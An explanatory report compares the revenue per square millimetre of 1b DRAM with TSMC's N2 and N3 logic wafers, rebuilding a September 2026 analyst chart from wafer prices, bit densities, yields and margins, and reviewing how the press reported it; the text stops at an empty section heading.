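# DRAM and leading-edge logic compared by value per square millimetre, September 2026

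## How memory and logic chips are made, priced and measured

Logic chips, such as central processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), do a computer's computing. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the programs and data that the processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. Factories make both from the same kind of silicon disc, so one can compare how much money each brings in per square millimetre. *DRAM-Silizium wird wertvoller als moderne Compute-Chips* (Schräer, 2026) describes a September 2026 chart in which the chip analyst Kurnal valued a recent generation of DRAM at $0.654 per square millimetre and the newest process of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced logic chips, at $0.424. The two figures rest on different kinds of price, and how comparable they are depends on how companies make and sell each kind of chip.

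### From wafer to working dies

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across and about three quarters of a millimetre thick. Machines build the circuits on it in layers. They lay down a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted parts, implant other atoms to change how the silicon conducts, and repeat these steps many times. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical circuits. Machines test each circuit electrically, then saw the wafer into rectangles called dies. Those that pass go on to packaging, which gives each die a protective case and electrical contacts.

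A 300 mm wafer has an area of π × 150² = 70,686 mm², so every $10,000 of wafer price equals about 14 cents per square millimetre. That figure uses the wafer's whole area, but only part of it can be sold.

Some of the wafer's area is lost at the rim, because rectangular dies do not fill a circle and fabs leave a narrow ring unused. A ring 3 mm wide would take 2,799 mm², or 4% of the wafer. Sawing the dies apart uses up more area. With cutting lanes 0.075 mm wide, a die 10 mm square occupies about 1.5% more than its own area. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for estimating chip costs, allows for both losses by shrinking the circle and enlarging the dies before counting how many fit. The paper also points out that a saw blade cuts right across the wafer, which forces the dies onto a regular grid. Cutting with plasma allows a looser arrangement.

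For a quick estimate there is a formula, which *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a costing of smart-card chips, gives in this form (leaving out any dies that the maker sacrifices for tests):

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer diameter and A is the die area. The first term is the wafer area divided by the die area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies along the rim, a correction that matters more for larger dies.

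A defect, such as a speck of dust or a flaw in one film, can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* sets out the simplest model, Y = exp(−D₀A), where D₀ is the average number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so its yield is lower on the same wafer. The table applies both formulas to dies of 100 mm² and 800 mm², assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre. That defect figure is a round number for illustration and does not describe any particular fab.

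| | 100 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on the wafer | 640 | 64 |
| Share of wafer area in whole dies | 91% | 72% |
| Yield | 90% | 45% |
| Working dies | 579 | 29 |
| Share of wafer area in working dies | 82% | 33% |

DRAM dies are usually smaller than 100 mm², while the largest AI processors come close to 858 mm² (26 × 33 mm), the most that a standard lithography machine can expose at once.

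The simple model somewhat underestimates yield. Defects tend to cluster, so a few dies have several each and more of the others have none. Graening and colleagues therefore use Y = (1 + D₀A/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 3, the yield of the 800 mm² die rises from 45% to 49%. Makers also salvage some faulty dies. DRAM has spare rows and columns of cells that can replace faulty ones, and processor companies sell chips with a defective core switched off.

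The cost of a working die is the wafer price divided by the number of working dies. A finished chip also includes the cost of testing and packaging. In the smart-card example, a wafer at about €2,250 gives roughly 6,121 working chips of 10 mm², or €0.37 of silicon in each, and testing and packaging add €0.23. For a chip that small, comparing wafer prices alone would leave out more than a third of the cost.

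### The DRAM cell and bit density

DRAM stores each bit, a 0 or 1, in a cell made of a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, and a transistor, which connects or disconnects the capacitor. The cells lie in a grid, with one wire (the wordline) along each row and another (the bitline) along each column. A voltage on the wordline turns on the transistors in its row, letting charge flow between the capacitors and their bitlines.

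A freshly written cell holds a charge of only about 40,000 electrons, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) in *The Memory Wall*, a technical history from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The bitline weakens that signal roughly fivefold before it reaches the sense amplifier, the circuit that detects the signal and restores it to full strength. The capacitor also leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite its cells as often as every 32 milliseconds or so, which is why the memory is called "dynamic".

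Bit density is the capacity of a die divided by its area, in gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²). A 16-gigabit die of 50 mm², to take a made-up case, has a density of 0.32 Gb/mm². If memory sells for $1 per gigabit, that die brings in $0.32 per square millimetre. (Chip makers count in gigabits and shops in gigabytes; eight gigabits make one gigabyte.)

The figure covers the whole die, not just the cells. Engineers measure cell size in units of F², where F is the smallest feature of the process, generally the width of a wordline or bitline. DRAM cells have measured 6F² since 2007. With F at 15 nanometres, one cell would take up 1,350 square nanometres, and about 740 million would fit in a square millimetre. Real dies hold considerably fewer cells per square millimetre because sense amplifiers, control circuits and external connections also need space.

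At its peak, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, or grew 58% a year. Over the past decade it has only doubled, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), which works out at 7% a year. Much of the slowdown comes from the capacitor, which has to hold enough charge on a shrinking footprint. It has become a tube nearly 100 times as tall as it is wide, and etching billions of such holes straight and evenly is exceptionally hard. The sense amplifiers also have to shrink along with the bitlines, which makes them less sensitive just as the signal gets weaker. Two makers adopted extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, without much gain in density. TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*, an analysis of a recent Micron chip, describes makers changing lithography, materials, transistors and capacitors all at once to keep density rising.

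DRAM density is still rising. Samsung's latest process delivers about 70% more bits per wafer than its process of two generations earlier, if yields are equal. That is a large increase by the standard of a decade in which density only doubled.

DRAM makers use much the same memory cells in several products. DDR5 is the current standard type for PCs and servers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM dies, typically 8 or 12, connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. It sits beside an AI processor in the same package and is designed to move more data per second. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, while a DRAM chip for phones has 16. According to Micron, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, HBM takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5.

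### Why "2 nm" and "1b" are not sizes on one scale

DRAM makers name their recent generations 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. The 1 stands for a feature size between 10 and 19 nanometres, and the letter gives only the generation's place in the order. Micron uses Greek letters for the last three, so its 1γ corresponds to 1c. Each company decides what counts as a new generation, so 1b dies from different makers may differ in density. Old generations stay in production for years. *Fab Tracker Q226*, a 2026 survey of chip factories, lists the Chinese maker CXMT as producing 1y in volume and still increasing its output of 1z.

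N3 and N2 are TSMC's names for its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre logic processes. N2 brought a new shape of transistor, "gate-all-around", in which the gate, the electrode that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. The numbers in such names once followed the length of the transistor's gate, but they no longer do. A "2 nm" transistor is many times larger than 2 nanometres, and the name means little more than "the generation after 3 nm".

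The 1b and N2 processes are good at different things, so it would be wrong to conclude that 1b is five or ten times coarser. Logic needs fast transistors and many layers of wiring, whereas DRAM needs tall capacitors and transistors that hardly leak. When a logic chip has to store its own data, it uses another kind of memory, SRAM, which takes up much more space. *The Memory Wall*, by Patel and colleagues, gives the area of an SRAM cell as about 120F², compared with 6F² for DRAM.

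### A fee for a wafer, or the price of a chip

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips others design and sell. A customer such as Nvidia, AMD or Apple sends in a design and pays for each processed wafer. The customer normally bears the loss from faulty dies, pays for packaging, and sells the finished product at the market price. The wafer fee rises steeply with each generation. Graening and colleagues assume that a square millimetre of processed silicon costs $0.034 on an old 40-nanometre process, $0.13 at 7 nanometres and $0.29 at 3. Customers accept this because they can charge high prices for the resulting chips. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* describes the leading edge as a premium tier for companies that turn scarce silicon into very valuable systems.

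Samsung, SK hynix and Micron design their own DRAM, make it in their own fabs and sell it as finished chips and modules. By 2024 the three held more than 95% of the DRAM market. Their products follow common standards and are largely interchangeable, so the companies compete heavily on price. They do not ordinarily sell processed wafers, so DRAM wafers have no market price to compare with TSMC's wafer prices. Analysts have to calculate DRAM's value per square millimetre from the price per bit instead.

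The problem with Kurnal's comparison, as Schräer points out, is that the TSMC figure is an assumed price for manufacturing, while the DRAM figure is possible sales revenue. The DRAM figure therefore includes the memory maker's profit, but the TSMC figure excludes Nvidia's profit on a GPU.

TSMC, which makes logic chips, may move into DRAM. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a November report by The Information that TSMC has begun planning an advanced type of DRAM at Nvidia's request. As of that report, the company was still only considering the move.

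### Which price of memory

DRAM has several prices at any one time, and they can lie far apart.

The spot price is the price of chips for immediate delivery on the open market. The usual source is DRAMeXchange, a price service that belongs to the research firm TrendForce and updates its quotes three times a day. The traders are mostly module makers (companies that mount chips on memory sticks), distributors and brokers. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*, parts of which date from 2022 and 2023, puts the spot market at 5–10% of production. That share may well have changed since, but most memory is certainly sold elsewhere.

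Memory makers sell most DRAM to large buyers at negotiated contract prices. The FAQ describes contract terms of two weeks to a month, but more recent accounts describe quarterly negotiations. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), for example, reports that suppliers and cloud companies were still negotiating server DRAM prices for a quarter that had already begun. The deals are confidential. According to its *Price Information Center*, DRAMeXchange asks PC makers what they paid and memory makers what they charged, then publishes only the high, low and average prices.

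Spot prices tend to run above contract prices when memory is scarce and below them when sellers want to clear stock. In early March 2026, spot prices were above contract prices, and buyers were delaying purchases until second-quarter talks began, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026).

Long-term agreements fix supply for a year or more. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that they are becoming more common among large buyers, who therefore rely less on the spot market. These agreements also make published prices harder to interpret. DRAMeXchange excludes special deals with strategic customers from its contract prices, so the average price a memory maker receives can differ from every quoted price.

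A DRAM chip's price also depends on its grade. Branded chips have passed the maker's full set of tests and carry its name. An eTT ("effectively tested") chip has been only partly tested, and module makers buy it and print their own trademark on it, according to Apacer's *What Sets Industrial-Grade DRAM Modules Apart*. On 11 March 2026, DRAMeXchange (2026) quoted an average of $39.57 for a branded 16-gigabit DDR5 chip and $21.15 for the eTT version. Individual quotes for the branded chip that day ranged from $26 to $52.

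## The September 2026 chart and its arithmetic

Kurnal, also known as Kurnal Insights, posts on X as Kurnalsalts. Silva's short article on the hardware site KitGuru, *New DRAM value‑per‑area chart draws attention amid rising memory prices*, links to the original post. The post's ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to the evening of 20 September 2026 (UTC). Besides 1b DRAM and TSMC's N2, the chart covers older DRAM generations and N3.

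On 22 September, Shilov (2026) brought the chart to the much larger readership of Tom's Hardware in *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips*, under the subheading "But there is a catch." The next day, the portal Sina (新浪网, 2026) republished *AI需求推动DRAM价值飙升*, a Chinese summary of that article from the site Expreview. On 24 September, *AI發 메모리 호황에 D램 가치, TSMC 첨단 공정 추월* (진, 2026) gave a fuller account in ZDNet Korea, with the inputs and a list of what the calculation omits. German, Russian and further Chinese reports followed on 25 September.

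### Rebuilding the figures

The logic side needs one input per process, the price of a processed wafer. Kurnal assumed $20,000 for N3 and $30,000 for N2 and divided each by the area of the whole wafer:

N3: $20,000 ÷ 70,686 mm² = $0.283 per mm²

N2: $30,000 ÷ 70,686 mm² = $0.424 per mm²

Both prices are industry estimates that TSMC has not confirmed, though the $30,000 figure also appears in TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*.

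On the DRAM side, Kurnal multiplied a price per gigabit by the bit density. The price is $1.50 per gigabit for every generation, and only the density changes:

1y: $1.50 × 0.219 Gb/mm² = $0.329 per mm²

1z: $1.50 × 0.273 Gb/mm² = $0.410 per mm²

1b: $1.50 × 0.436 Gb/mm² = $0.654 per mm²

The 1b figure is 1.54 times the N2 figure and 2.31 times the N3 figure. The 1z figure is 4% below N2, and the 1y figure is well below N2 but above N3. So the claim that DRAM has overtaken TSMC's newest process applies to 1b, not to DRAM in general.

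A wafer covered edge to edge with 1b DRAM, at 0.436 gigabits per square millimetre, would hold about 30,800 gigabits, or 3,850 gigabytes. At $1.50 per gigabit, that memory would sell for about $46,200. TSMC would have to raise its price for an N2 wafer from $30,000 to about $46,200 to match that.

The single DDR5 price used for all three generations suits the 1b figure best. It is reasonable for DDR5 chips, because a buyer of a 16-gigabit chip pays for capacity and speed and has little reason to care which process the maker used. But the older processes mostly make other products. According to 新浪网, 1z now goes mainly into DDR4 (the previous standard for PCs and servers) and LPDDR5 (a low-power type for phones), with some DDR5. Samsung and SK hynix use 1b as their main process for DDR5 and for HBM3E, and SK hynix also uses it for HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. The 1y and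 1z figures are more hypothetical, since they assume that all the silicon made on those processes sells at the DDR5 price.

### Where the densities come from

The densities are the most poorly documented input. 진 and 新浪网 give all three without saying whose chips they describe or who measured them, and Silva repeats the 1b figure in the same way. Such figures normally come from a teardown, in which a laboratory such as TechInsights opens a chip's package and measures the die. The densities are given to three decimal places, which suggests that somebody measured particular dies, but none of the three reports cites a teardown, so the figures can be attributed only to Kurnal.

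These figures are also unlikely to hold exactly for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron alike. Each maker has its own 1b process, and density also varies between products made on the same process, because phone and server memory dies give different amounts of space to non-cell circuits. It is safer to read 0.436 as the density of one good 1b die than as an industry average.

The figures are at least consistent with each other. A 16-gigabit die measures 36.7 mm² at 0.436 Gb/mm², compared with 58.6 mm² at the 1z density and 73.1 mm² at 1y. Density rises 60% over the two generations from 1z to 1b, close to the 70% that Patel and colleagues report for Samsung between 1a and 1c. The reported figures don't include 1a. If density rose by the same percentage in each generation from 1z to 1b, 1a would have about 0.345 Gb/mm² and a value of $0.52 per square millimetre, also above N2's.

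At $1.50 per gigabit, DRAM would only fall to the N2 figure if the 1b density were 0.283 Gb/mm², which is 35% below Kurnal's number and barely above the density given for 1z. A maker's 1b process would have to have gained almost no density over two generations, which is hard to believe of any of the three makers. Differences between makers can change the ratio of 1.54, but they probably can't push it below 1.

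### Checking the price

The Tom's Hardware article included a check on the $1.50, which Silva relays. On 21 September, DRAMeXchange's average spot price for a 16-gigabit DDR5 eTT (partly tested) chip was $24.80. That is $1.55 per gigabit, and:

$1.55 × 0.436 Gb/mm² = $0.676 per mm²

At this price, the ratio to N2 rises from 1.54 to 1.59. The 1z figure is $0.423, less than a cent from N2's.

The check is not fully independent, because Silva describes Kurnal's $1.50 as a spot-price assumption, so it probably came from the same market and was rounded slightly. The agreement shows that Kurnal did not pick an extreme price. It does not test the densities or the wafer prices, or settle whether a spot price suits makers that sell mostly on contract, which 진 questions.

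### The break-even price

The whole chart reduces to one formula. Let p be the price of DRAM per gigabit, D the bit density, A the area of a wafer and W the price of a processed logic wafer. The ratio of DRAM's value per area to the logic figure is then

R = p × D × A / W

For 1b against N2, this gives 1.50 × 0.436 × 70,686 / 30,000 = 1.54. Setting R to 1 and solving for p gives the DRAM price at which the two sides are equal:

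p = W / (D × A)

The break-even price against N2 is $30,000 / (0.436 × 70,686), or about $0.97 per gigabit, at which a 16-gigabit chip would sell for $15.57. Against N3 it is about $0.65 per gigabit, or $10.38 per chip. The table gives the same calculation for all three generations.

| DRAM generation | Density (Gb/mm²) | Value per mm² at $1.50/Gb | Ratio to N3 | Ratio to N2 | Break-even price of a 16 Gb chip, against N3 | Break-even price of a 16 Gb chip, against N2 |
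|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1y | 0.219 | $0.329 | 1.16 | 0.77 | $20.67 | $31.01 |
| 1z | 0.273 | $0.410 | 1.45 | 0.96 | $16.58 | $24.87 |
| 1b | 0.436 | $0.654 | 2.31 | 1.54 | $10.38 | $15.57 |

The price of a chip could fall by 37% from $24.80 before 1b dropped to the level of N2, and by 58% before it dropped to the level of N3. Those are large falls, but DRAM is a commodity with a volatile price, so the break-even price is more useful than the ratio, which describes one week in September. Readers can compare an earlier or later chip price with $15.57 to see whether 1b or N2 is ahead, as long as the density and the wafer price still apply.

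Because the formula only multiplies and divides, errors in its inputs compound, and several moderate errors in the same direction could overturn the result. If the true DRAM price and the true density were each 14% lower than Kurnal assumed, and the true N2 wafer price 14% higher, the ratio would be almost exactly 1. With two unofficial wafer prices and three unsourced densities, three such errors all favouring DRAM are unlikely but possible, and the second decimal place of 1.54 means very little.

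### A processing fee against the price of a finished product

The "catch" in the Tom's Hardware subheading is the mismatch between the sales value of finished memory and a fee for processing a wafer. This is a more basic problem than the quality of the inputs. Schräer also describes it, and Silva and 진 give the same warning.

How serious this objection is depends on the question the chart is meant to answer. If the question is what a fab's owner earns from its silicon, the objection is much weaker, because both numbers are the revenue of the company that processed the wafer, before its own costs. TSMC's revenue from an N2 wafer is the fee it charges, and Samsung's revenue from a DRAM wafer is the price of the chips on it. Nvidia's profit on a GPU is excluded because Nvidia does not own the fab.

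The remaining corrections all lower DRAM's figure. The chart counts the whole wafer as saleable. This hardly affects TSMC's revenue, because the customer normally bears the loss, but a DRAM maker earns nothing from incomplete dies at the rim or dies that fail. By the standard formula, about 1,816 whole dies of 36.7 mm² fit on a wafer. If 90% of them work (a round number for illustration), the maker has 1,634 chips to sell. At $24 each, or $1.50 per gigabit, they bring in about $39,200 instead of $46,200, and the ratio to N2 falls from 1.54 to 1.31. The maker could lose 35% of the wafer's area in total before its revenue fell to the N2 figure of $30,000.

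The DRAM maker also pays for packaging and testing, which TSMC's wafer fee does not cover. Even at a dollar per chip, another made-up figure, these costs would take only 4% off the $24 selling price.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, gives a stricter comparison. Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, reports that Micron had revenue of $54.23 billion at a gross margin of 87%. James (2026), in *Nanya to quadruple capital spending to $6.2 billion in 2027*, gives 79.5% for Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese DRAM maker, in a quarter when its shipments fell and its prices rose by more than 70%. Applied to the $39,200 above, Micron's margin would leave about $34,100 per wafer and Nanya's about $31,200. Both amounts are more than TSMC's revenue from an N2 wafer before any costs are deducted.

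This rough calculation applies a whole company's margin, earned on many products at many prices, to one chip at one spot price. Nanya's figure also dates from the second quarter, before the price in the chart. Gross margin excludes research and development, which at a memory maker includes designing the chip. Still, the result is clear enough to support 진's conclusion that memory makers' profit per wafer must have risen to an extraordinary level, since DDR5 costs less to produce than TSMC's most advanced logic.

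The comparison is much less accurate as a statement about chip prices. By the chart's figures, 100 mm² of 1b DRAM sells for $65.40 and 100 mm² of N2 silicon costs $42.40. The N2 figure is only part of what the silicon in a processor costs, because the customer also pays for the rim of the wafer and for dies that fail. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, as in the earlier example, a $30,000 wafer would yield 579 working dies of 100 mm² at about $52 each, or 29 working dies of 800 mm² at about $1,030 each. The larger dies would cost $1.29 per square millimetre, about twice the 1b figure, before packaging and the customer's profit.

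Omitting wafer losses therefore has opposite effects on the two questions. The losses reduce what a DRAM maker earns, which weakens the chart's result. They also raise what a logic customer pays for each working chip, which makes the N2 figure an even worse proxy for a processor's price. 진 lists edge loss, sawing loss, faulty dies and the cost of advanced packaging among the things missing from the logic figure. These all matter to Nvidia or Apple, but they affect TSMC's income from a wafer only indirectly.

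The customer's profit also adds to the price of a logic chip. In an older example from SemiAnalysis' *AI Server Cost Analysis*, Nvidia sold its DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, for around $270,000 and made a gross profit of almost $190,000 on each. The price was more than three times the cost of everything in the machine, including memory and cooling. The H100 is several years old, and its margin does not carry over to chips made on N2. But a logic chip has to sell for only 54% more than the nominal wafer fee for its area to match 1b DRAM, and a company in Nvidia's position can easily charge that much.

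### From "value" to "cost"

Part of the confusion began with the headlines. The Tom's Hardware headline opens with "Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips on a per-area basis", which is the version of the claim that does not hold up. The warning appears only in the subheading and the text. The Chinese summary on Sina has a similar headline, but its text includes a warning that the logic figures do not fully account for yield and are not the chips' final selling prices.

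The Russian site iXBT repeated the story without the warning. MPAK (2026), in *Память DRAM настолько породажала*, says that memory now costs more per square millimetre than the most modern chips TSMC makes at 2 nanometres. The article derives the $0.424 from a $30,000 wafer, so readers could spot the problem, but it treats the fee for the wafer as the price of the chips. It adds that even the older 1z memory roughly matches the 2-nanometre process on this measure, which it calls impossible in a normal market.

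Kurnal's figure of $0.654 per square millimetre of 1b DRAM is a selling price, but DoNews' *1b DRAM晶圆单位成本较台积电N2高54%* ("1b DRAM wafer unit cost 54% higher than TSMC's N2", 2026) reports it as a cost. At gross margins like those of Nanya and Micron, production would account for only about 9 to 13 cents of it. Schräer warned on the same day that the chart does not mean a DRAM chip has become more expensive to manufacture than a modern processor or GPU.

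The body of the DoNews article also undermines its headline. It describes 1b as simpler to make than N2, with a higher yield, and then attributes the high "cost" to a memory shortage. But a shortage lets sellers charge more for a chip without making it more expensive to process. The article also calls 1b a "sub-10-nanometre" process, although it belongs to the 10-nanometre class, and ends with a notice that an AI model generated the text.

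The analyst's name, Kurnal, also changed in translation. Both iXBT and DoNews credit "Kernel Insight", and DoNews calls it Korean. The change likely originated with ZDNet Korea, which iXBT lists as a source. 진 writes the name in Korean letters as 커널 인사이트, and 커널 is also the Korean spelling of the English word "kernel", so it was translated back as "Kernel".

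## TSMC's 2-nanometre wafer and the processors cut from it

TSMC keeps its wafer prices confidential. When Reuters asked in July 2026 about planned price increases, a spokesperson said the company does not comment on pricing, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. Every public figure for an N2 or N3 wafer, including the two in Kurnal's chart, is therefore a leak or an outsider's estimate.

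TSMC also has no single wafer price, because each customer negotiates its own. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* says that Apple, the largest buyer of TSMC's newest processes, probably pays less than its peers. The price AMD, Nvidia or Qualcomm pays depends on how much it orders and how much of that order is for leading-edge processes.

### Where the $30,000 comes from

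The N2 estimate goes back at least to a story in Taiwan's Commercial Times, published when TSMC was still making trial chips. According to SemiWiki forum member fansink's summary, *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Reportedly Set to Double in Price*, an N2 wafer would cost twice as much as a 4- or 5-nanometre one, possibly more than $30,000. The industry had previously expected N2 to cost around $25,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gave prices of about $15,000 for the 4- and 5-nanometre wafers and $18,500 for N3, and called $30,000 a very rough estimate.

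In 2025 the Commercial Times again put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000, roughly 66% more than N3, according to TechSpot. That implies an N3 price of about $18,000. In October, EE Times reported a rumour that N2 would cost over 50% more than N3. With N3 at around $20,000, that also implies an N2 price of $30,000 or more.

The same month, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) passed on a report that N2 would cost only 10–20% more than N3. PhoneArena applied those percentages to a $20,000 N3 wafer and got $22,000–24,000 for N2. TechNode (2025) used the same percentages but put the average N3 wafer at $25,000–27,000, which brought N2 back to about $30,000.

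Reporters have reached $30,000 for an N2 wafer by doubling an N3 price of $15,000, adding 66% to $18,000, adding 50% to $20,000, and adding 10–20% to a price above $25,000. They disagree far more about the N3 price than about the N2 price. People in the trade may know the N2 price and be guessing at the older one, or reporters may have fitted different percentages to a single rumour that has circulated since trial production. The repetition of $30,000 is weak evidence for either explanation.

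*IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025) makes the best-argued dissent. It was written for TechInsights, which sells cost models of chip manufacturing. Before N3 entered production, TechInsights forecast a wafer price below $20,000, while several of its clients insisted it would be $20,000 to $25,000. Once production began, the firm worked backwards from TSMC's accounts and concluded that the price for large orders was thousands of dollars below $20,000. It also expected N2 wafers to sell for less than $30,000, at least to customers ordering average to high volumes.

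Jones also questioned whether customers would accept the higher price. TSMC had announced that N2 would fit at least 1.15 times as much circuitry into the same area as N3, so if the wafer cost 1.5 times as much, each transistor would become about 30% more expensive. This argument now looks weaker, because customers have since ordered N2 in very large quantities. They may be paying less than $30,000 per wafer, as Jones expected, or they may have been willing to pay more per transistor. The analysis of TSMC's accounts is better evidence, although TechInsights was checking its own forecast with its own model.

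If Jones is right, the chart understates DRAM's lead, because a cheaper logic wafer lowers logic's value per square millimetre. Only a higher logic wafer price would weaken Kurnal's result.

### The increases for 2026 and 2027

Wafer prices have probably risen since those estimates. TechSpot reported increases from January 2026 averaging 3–4% for processes below 5 nanometres and reaching 10% for the most advanced. It also reported further increases for N2 every year for four years. SemiMedia's *TSMC to raise sub-5nm wafer prices by up to 10% in 2026* (2025) put the increase at 8–10%. If the 2025 price was $30,000, it could have reached $33,000 by the time of Kurnal's chart.

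The reported price increases for 2027 grew as the year approached. In July 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that base prices would rise 5–10%, depending on the customer and the product. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, also reported a surcharge of 10–15% for customers who want more capacity for high-performance computing chips than they originally ordered, which would bring the total increase to as much as 25%.

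In October the Korean outlet ddaily reported that TSMC had already decided to raise prices by 10–20% and planned a further 6–8% increase on its most advanced wafers for the first quarter of 2027. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) relays that story, which attributes the extra increase to manufacturing and electricity costs. It also describes a surge in N2 orders, with TSMC raising its order target by 15–20% and some customers unable to get more wafers. By November, Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of higher prices, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) put the expected increases at 10% to more than 20%. The article covers TSMC and other foundries together, so it does not confirm the ddaily figures for N2.

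These reports may partly describe the same increase, so adding them all up gives an upper limit and not a forecast. Starting from $30,000, the highest reported increases would give:

$30,000 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.08 ≈ $42,800

The table compares 1b DRAM, at Kurnal's $0.654 per square millimetre, with the range of N2 prices.

| N2 wafer price | Basis | Price per mm² of wafer | 1b DRAM relative to N2 |
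|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 10% above a $20,000 N3 wafer | $0.311 | 2.10 |
| $25,000 | Expectation before the $30,000 reports | $0.354 | 1.85 |
| $30,000 | Kurnal's assumption | $0.424 | 1.54 |
| $33,000 | With a 10% increase in 2026 | $0.467 | 1.40 |
| $42,800 | With the highest increases reported for 2026 and 2027 | $0.605 | 1.08 |

For N3, a wafer price of $18,500 gives a ratio of 2.50 and $27,000 gives 1.71. DRAM is therefore worth more per square millimetre at every wafer price reported for N2 or N3. It is also worth slightly more than A16, the process that follows N2, for which Tom's Hardware lists a rumoured wafer price of $45,000, or $0.637 per square millimetre.

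DRAM's lead in the last row of the table is too small to rely on. After rim losses and faulty dies, a wafer of 1b DRAM brings in about $39,200 at September 2026 prices. That is more than TSMC's wafer price of $33,000, but less than the $42,800 a customer would pay in 2027 if all the reported increases applied. DRAM prices will also have changed by then.

### What a working square millimetre costs the buyer

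The $0.424 figure does not account for the area a chip designer loses at the wafer's edge and to faulty dies. DRAM buyers pay $1.50 per gigabit for working memory, so the $0.654 figure is already a price per good square millimetre, including packaging. Comparing what buyers pay means adjusting the N2 figure to the same basis, which requires a yield.

TSMC said in its 2025 annual report that N2 had made excellent progress in yield and had entered volume production that year. The company has also shown a chart of N2's defect density (defects per unit of area) falling over time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes the density as lower than N3's at the same stage of development. Neither source gives a yield for any product.

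The most widely repeated yield figure, 90%, comes from a small test array of SRAM, the fast memory that logic chips contain. According to Jones, TSMC reported an average yield above 80% and a peak above 90% for this 256-megabit array. Jones gives a density of 25 megabits per square millimetre for such arrays at 7 nanometres, so the array would measure about 10 mm² on that process and less on N2. A 100 mm² phone processor has at least ten times the area. If each tenth of it had a 90% chance of being free of defects, the whole die would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

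The calculation shows that a 90% yield on a tiny array reveals little about the yield of a large chip. The 35% figure is not a reliable estimate of N2's real yield, because the test result dates from 2024, before volume production, and processors usually have spare SRAM cells to replace faulty ones. Tom's Hardware writes of a later TSMC process that a good SRAM result indicates few defects and an even process, but that a commercial processor also has to function correctly and reach its intended speed and power consumption.

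Taiwan News reported a yield approaching 70% during pilot production. Yield depends on die size, and phone processors are among the main early N2 products, so it is reasonable to apply 70% to a phone-sized die. In September 2026, the headlines collected in 鉅亨網's *#2奈米 新聞* covered four N2 phone chips: Apple's A20 Pro, MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6. The small die below is assumed to be 100 mm². Its yield is either 70% or, for a mature process, an assumed 90%.

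The large die is 800 mm², as in the earlier yield example. It is hypothetical, because the leading AI processors have not used N2 so far. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's current Blackwell generation uses 4NP, an older TSMC process. Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, for two Blackwell dies of about this size. A newer process would probably have a lower yield at first, so this range is somewhat generous for N2.

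As before, 640 of the small dies or 64 of the large ones fit on a wafer. The cost of a good square millimetre is the wafer price divided by the total area of the working dies. For the small die at 70% yield, that is $30,000 / (640 × 0.70 × 100 mm²) = $0.67.

| Die | Yield | Working dies per wafer (average) | Cost per working die, $30,000 wafer | Cost per good mm², $30,000 wafer | Cost per good mm², $22,000 wafer |
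|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 90% | 576 | $52 | $0.52 | $0.38 |
| 100 mm² | 70% | 448 | $67 | $0.67 | $0.49 |
| 800 mm² | 70% | 44.8 | $670 | $0.84 | $0.61 |
| 800 mm² | 60% | 38.4 | $781 | $0.98 | $0.72 |
| 800 mm² | 40% | 25.6 | $1,172 | $1.46 | $1.07 |

At $30,000 per wafer and a 90% yield, the small N2 die costs 23% more per square millimetre than the chart's $0.424, which reduces DRAM's lead from 54% to 26%. At a 70% yield, it costs slightly more than 1b DRAM. The large die at a 60% yield costs 2.3 times the chart's figure and about 1.5 times as much as DRAM.

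N2 and DRAM cost a buyer the same at a yield of 72% for the small die and 90% for the large one. Few dies of 800 mm² could reach 90% on any process. These break-even yields also depend on the wafer price. At $22,000 a wafer, the small die's yield would have to fall to 53% before its silicon cost as much as 1b DRAM, which seems unlikely for a process in its second year of volume production. DRAM may well be more expensive than the silicon in phone chips, even after yield losses, especially for a customer with Apple's bargaining power.

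The table leaves out the many imperfect large dies that designers can salvage, which lower the effective cost of the others. It also leaves out the added cost to designers of packaging and testing, which the DRAM price already includes.

### The selling price of a finished AI processor

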